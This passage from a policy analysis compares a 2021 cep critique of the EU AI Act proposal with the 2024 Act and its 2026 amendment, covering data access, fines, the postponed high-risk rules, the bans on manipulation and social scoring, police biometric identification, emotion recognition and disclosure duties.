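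### Access to data and source code

Article 64 of the 2021 proposal gave supervisory authorities full access to training and test data, including remote access. They could also obtain the source code on a reasoned request if they needed it to assess a high-risk system. Kullas and Harta accept that access to data makes supervision easier. But providers often delete data quickly or never store them, especially personal data, so the law would have to clarify how this duty fits with the GDPR. Source code is usually an important trade secret, and Kullas and Harta want authorities to obtain it only as a last resort. They also consider remote access a high security risk.

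The 2024 Act limits authorities' access to source code, as the Centrum für Europäische Politik and DIGITALEUROPE had both demanded. Under Article 74(13), authorities may demand the code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have not settled the question. This probably hinders supervisors little, because the code that trains a neural network reveals much less about its decisions than the training data and the finished model do.

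Authorities can still get remote access to data, subject to security safeguards, and the conflict with data protection is only partly resolved. Article 18 of the 2024 Act obliges providers to keep technical documentation for ten years but does not mention the data sets themselves. The 2026 amendment requires providers to delete sensitive data used for bias correction once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An authority that investigates a discriminatory recruitment program three years later may therefore have a right to full access but find that the provider has already deleted the data. The AI Office can now order companies under its supervision to retain data, but this does not help if they have already deleted them.

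### The European Artificial Intelligence Board

Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission would chair the Board of national supervisors, convene its meetings and prepare the agenda. Kullas and Harta wanted the Board to be more than an auxiliary of the Commission. They asked that it have the right to act on its own initiative and to issue recommendations that national authorities must follow or give reasons for not following. Their model was the board in the proposed Digital Services Act, a law for online platforms.

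They hoped that this would strengthen national authorities against the Commission. It would strengthen them only as a group, because any individual authority that disagrees with the others must explain why. The model also did not fully suit their purpose, because the Commission was to chair that board too.

In the 2024 Act, a representative of a member state chairs the Board, which goes further than cep had asked. The Board may issue recommendations and opinions on its own initiative, but national authorities do not have to explain why they ignore them, so the recommendations have less force than cep wanted.

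The 2026 amendment shifts power back to the Commission. Its AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, it also solely supervises systems based on a general-purpose model that the same company developed. National authorities can ask the Office to investigate any of these systems, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

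### Fines

The 2021 proposal set the highest fines, up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, for banned uses of AI and for breaches of the data requirements. Breaches of other duties carried fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover. In both cases the limit was the higher of the two amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *Draft EU Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Proposes Fines of up to 6%* (2021) notes for the top category.

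Kullas and Harta accept that fines must deter large corporations. But they see no reason for the maximum to be 50 percent higher than under the GDPR (€20 million or 4 percent of annual turnover), and they claim that it exceeds the usual level in EU law. They fear that high fines combined with undefined legal terms will discourage small companies in particular from developing AI.

The comparison with the GDPR is correct only for the top category of fines. For most high-risk duties, the proposed maximum was the same as in the GDPR. The claim about EU law in general is wrong. Since 1962, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of turnover for breaches of competition law. In December 2020, a year before cep's analysis, it proposed fines of up to 6 percent in the Digital Services Act and up to 10 percent in the Digital Markets Act, a law for the most powerful platforms.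 Kullas and Harta knew of the Digital Services Act proposal, since they recommended its board as a model.

Kullas and Harta's concern for small companies is much better founded, because of the fixed amounts. Under the proposed Digital Services Act, a company with a turnover of €10 million faced a fine of at most €600,000. Under the 2021 AI proposal, the same company faced up to €30 million, three times its annual turnover, if its training data contained errors. Kullas and Harta could have pressed this point harder, since they argued that no provider could avoid such errors. An authority would have been very unlikely to impose such a sum, because the proposal required member states to consider the economic viability of small providers. But an investor who reads the law before funding a start-up will still notice the maximum.

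The 2024 Act solves most of this problem. Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, limits fines for breaches of high-risk duties to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, and the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. The table compares the limits for a small company with €10 million in turnover and a corporation with €10 billion.

| Annual turnover | 2021 proposal, data requirements | 2021 proposal, other high-risk duties | 2024 Act, high-risk duties |
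|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €30 million | €20 million | €300,000 |
| €10 billion | €600 million | €400 million | €300 million |

For a breach of the data requirements, the limit fell by 99 percent for the small company and by half for the corporation. A company with the same €10 million in turnover but 300 employees had too many employees to count as medium-sized, so its limit was €15 million. The 2026 amendment extends the lower limit for breaches of high-risk duties to "small mid-cap enterprises", a new category for companies slightly too large to be medium-sized, so this company's limit would now also be €300,000. For banned practices, Parliament and Council instead raised the maximum to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

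### Late standards and the postponement

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later, but the harmonised standards were not ready in time. In the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the European Union explains that this delay and the late establishment of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected and put the start of the rules at risk. According to the Official Journal, the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028.

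This largely confirms cep's view that providers need standards to know what the law requires. In 2021 the Commission had hoped that providers could also manage with general engineering knowledge, but five years later the legislators did not want to rely on that. However, the authorities' lateness was a separate cause that standards would not have removed.

The delay also shows a drawback of cep's demand. The more a law depends on standards, the more the organisations that write them determine when people receive its protection. Kullas and Harta do not say what should happen if standards are late, whereas DIGITALEUROPE foresaw the problem and asked for a longer transition period. Parliament and Council have now set fixed dates, so the rules will start even if the standards are missing. Providers will then face the uncertainty that cep described in 2021, unless the Commission fills the gap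 with common specifications or guidance.

For people affected by high-risk systems, the postponement will last beyond the new dates, because the law does not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One sale before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A recruitment program first sold in November 2027 can therefore be sold to private employers indefinitely without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

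## Bans, biometric systems and the duty to inform

The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect the bans in Article 5 of the 2024 Act, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which explain the bans with many examples but do not bind the courts.

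In this part of the law, cep mostly wants stricter rules than the Commission proposed, but it fears that the ban on manipulation goes too far.

### Manipulation

The 2021 proposal banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. A second ban covered systems that do such harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Kullas and Harta object that the proposal did not define "subliminal" influence, physical harm or psychological harm. In their view the ban could therefore cover any AI-driven advertisement that leads people to do something they may later regret.

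Suppose an online shop uses AI to predict when a customer is most likely to spend money, and shows her an advertisement for €180 running shoes at that moment. She buys them and regrets it the next morning. She saw the advertisement but did not know why it appeared then. The proposal did not settle whether such hidden timing is a subliminal technique, so cep has a point here. But the ban also required physical or psychological harm, and financial loss alone did not count. Regret over the purchase would hardly qualify as psychological harm, so a court would almost certainly have allowed the advertisement.

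Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, by contrast, expected the bans to achieve little, because few providers would admit that they intended to distort behaviour and because harm often builds up without any single serious event. They thought the Commission's examples, such as an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers stay at the wheel for longer than is safe, "border on the fantastical". If some experts found the wording too wide and others too narrow, it probably did need definitions, even though cep picked a poor example.

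The 2024 Act widens the ban to include manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the ban applies even if nobody intended the effect on people's behaviour. It also protects people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. However, the harm must be "significant". The Act defines neither this word nor "subliminal", so providers have to look to the guidelines for definitions.

The European Commission describes subliminal stimuli as too brief or subtle to notice, such as images that flash up during a video. It counts financial loss as harm, and it assesses harm by its severity, scale and duration, whether it can be undone, and how vulnerable the victims are. It does not regard personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, so the ban is unlikely to affect the shoe shop. The shop would be manipulating its customers if it secretly read their emotions and offered them more expensive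 products at weak moments. If it pushed them into ruinous loans in this way, the ban would probably apply.

The Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. A shop that tricks a million customers out of €20 each may therefore fall outside this ban, but it can still break consumer law, which has no such threshold.

### Social scoring

The 2021 proposal's ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. Kullas and Harta want rules for private providers too, because social networks and cloud services can also collect large amounts of personal data and use it to rate people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw no clear reason to limit the ban to public authorities. They argued that a company which controls deliveries, telecommunications or transport can do as much harm by excluding people as the state can.

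Kullas and Harta would make an exception for people who have validly consented after receiving clear information that the company has not hidden in its terms and conditions. They also want to stop anyone from getting round the rules by using scores that someone else has calculated.

Consent gives people little protection when they need the service. If the largest rental website in a city accepted only applicants who agreed to a reliability score based on their social media posts, anyone who refused would lose access to most of the flats. Under the GDPR, such consent may not count as free if the company demands it for data processing that the contract does not require. Kullas and Harta may mean consent that passes this test when they write of "valid" consent, but they do not say so. Even a voluntary score could pressure people, since applicants with good scores would show them and landlords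 would soon distrust everyone else.

Taken literally, the rule on other people's scores would stop a bank from buying a credit score from an agency even if the borrower agreed. cep probably did not intend this, because it approves of the high-risk list, which allows credit checks under strict conditions.

The 2024 Act covers companies as well as authorities and has no exception for consent. It bans scoring people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The rental website would probably break the law, because posts about holidays and politics have no obvious connection with paying rent.

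According to the European Commission, a life insurer may not use irrelevant spending data from a customer's bank to set premiums, but a car insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car has recorded speeding, provided the increase is proportionate. The Commission also considers it illegal for a municipality to withdraw benefits over minor matters such as late library books, but only if AI helps to calculate the score, a restriction that cep criticised as not technology-neutral.

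This solution is better than cep's because consent does not make an unfair score fair, and fair scores need no special rule. It also partly addresses circumvention, because the ban can cover a company or authority that relies on someone else's score. Credit agencies can stay in business if they use relevant data.

### Biometric identification by the police

The 2021 proposal allowed the police to identify people live in public places only if this was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

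- searching for particular victims of crime or missing children;
- averting a concrete and immediate danger to life or limb, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects of certain offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The police could use real-time biometric identification only if national law permitted it and a court or an independent authority approved it. In urgent cases, the approval could come afterwards. These rules did not apply when the police identified people later from recordings. The proposal classified the software for that only as high-risk.

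Kullas and Harta think the law should take into account how long surveillance lasts and why it is carried out. In their view, the police should not be able to identify people continuously or over a long period unless they limit themselves to a particular past event, such as a crime recorded on camera.

cep is right that it makes no sense for a law to treat all face recognition searches of recordings alike just because they are not live. If 30,000 people crossed a city square every day, and the police ran the day's recordings through face recognition each night and stored the names, the delay would put this outside the limits on live identification. The police would still learn who met whom and who joined which demonstration, so cep's rule would forbid it. If someone robbed a kiosk on the square, the rule would let the police search only the four minutes around the robbery for the robber's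 face, which would affect perhaps a few dozen bystanders. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also criticised the gap in the limits for delayed identification and mentioned the identification of protesters after the event.

In recital 18 of the proposal, the Commission explained its stricter treatment of live identification by pointing to the immediate impact and the limited opportunities for further checks. If the software mistakes a passer-by for a wanted man, officers may stop him within minutes, whereas a detective with a recording has time to compare the faces. This justifies extra safeguards for live use, but not leaving later use without any comparable limits.

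cep's own wording has weaknesses too. If the police scan the square live for 30 days to find the kiosk robber, they are limiting themselves to a past event, so the rule seems to allow it. But the software would check 900,000 faces. If it raised a false alarm for only one in a thousand, there would still be 900 false alarms. A long search for someone who has announced an attack, on the other hand, would not concern a past event, and the rule would apparently forbid it.

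The 2024 Act still treats live and later identification differently, but it now limits both. Article 5 keeps three permitted purposes for live use and tightens some of them. For example, a suspect's offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police may look only for specific individuals, and they must normally assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system before using it.

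Under new rules in Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a court or an authority whose decisions are binding, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of objective facts directly linked to the offence. The article forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a real threat of an offence or a particular missing person. The nightly scan would therefore be illegal, and the kiosk search would be legal, probably even without approval.

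This is close to what cep wanted, because the reason for the search now matters. But the article sets no maximum duration, and a foreseeable threat is a much broader reason for a search than a crime recorded on video.

It is also one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it does not apply until December 2027. For programs already on the market by then, it does not apply until August 2030 unless they change significantly. The gap that cep found in 2021 is therefore still partly open, although general data protection law for the police applies in the meantime.

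Neither the proposal nor the 2024 Act bans the sale of live identification systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this because European companies can sell systems abroad that the police may not use at home. They gave the example of the French company Idemia, which sold face recognition to the police in Shanghai. Kullas and Harta do not raise the point.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

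The 2021 proposal required little more for these systems than that users inform the people concerned. Kullas and Harta regard the systems as a serious intrusion into private life. They also want a closed list of permitted purposes in the law and a particularly rigorous check of whether a system reliably produces correct results. They doubt, for instance, that software can tell people's political or sexual orientation from their appearance.

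The closed list of permitted purposes is necessary because accuracy alone does not protect people. In the hands of a hostile government, a program that correctly identified gay people would be more dangerous than one that guessed. But Kullas and Harta do not name any purpose they would permit, which leaves the hardest decision to others. A closed list would also forbid harmless uses that nobody had thought of, such as a music service that matches songs to listeners' moods.

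Accuracy is also difficult to prove. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 employees hold a certain political opinion, and that a program correctly classifies 90 percent of those who hold it and 90 percent of those who do not. It will find 45 of the 50 but also wrongly pick out 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of the people it picks out do not hold the opinion, although the provider can truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. The correct answer is often unclear for emotions, since a smile does not prove that someone is happy. The legislators express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems in recital 44 of the 2024 Act.

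The final AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere it is high-risk, and people must be told when it is used on them. According to the European Commission, the ban prevents a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices but not in its customers' voices. The ban covers employees and students because they depend on their employer or school. The software works no better on customers, so cep's doubts about accuracy apply equally to them.

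The ban is fairly strict within its limits. The European Commission extends it to job applicants and does not let employers use the medical exception to look for signs of burnout. The ban does not cover programs that infer emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. Systems that detect tiredness in drivers are also legal, because tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion.

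The 2024 Act also bans the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data. For political and sexual orientation, the ban is stricter than cep's proposal because it applies even to systems proven accurate.

Article 5 is more lenient about other characteristics. cep wanted the law to allow only the purposes it lists, whereas Article 5 allows any purpose it does not forbid. For example, it does not stop a shop from using a camera to estimate customers' ages and choose advertisements for them, although data protection law may.

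### The duty to inform

The 2021 proposal also required notice for chatbots and deepfakes, which are images, sound or video that AI has created or altered so that they falsely appear genuine. Kullas and Harta claim, without offering evidence, that these duties make people more willing to accept AI. The duties could also have the opposite effect, since a customer who learns that a machine is calling may hang up. A better argument for the duty is that people should know what they are dealing with, whether or not this makes them like AI more.

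Kullas and Harta want people to receive this information before they interact with a system, and want the same for deepfakes. Article 50(5) of the 2024 Act requires clear information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". A chatbot therefore complies if its first message states that it is an AI. The Act does not allow later notice, but it also does not require the advance notice that cep wanted.

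The timing of the notice hardly matters with a chatbot, because the user can close the window. It matters more with a camera that reads emotions at a shop entrance, because the camera has already filmed customers by the time they see a sign next to it. A sign outside the door would let them turn back.

The 2026 amendment barely changed these duties. It gave providers of generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark the output as artificial. Two new bans in Article 5 took effect on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

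The amendment left the older bans unchanged and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or sound of identifiable people without their consent. A label saying the picture is fake does not help a woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her. In 2021 cep had asked only for earlier notice of deepfakes.

The European Union defined the new bans far more precisely than the one on manipulation. A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to produce such material. The person shown must have given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent, a much clearer standard than the valid consent that cep wanted for social scoring.
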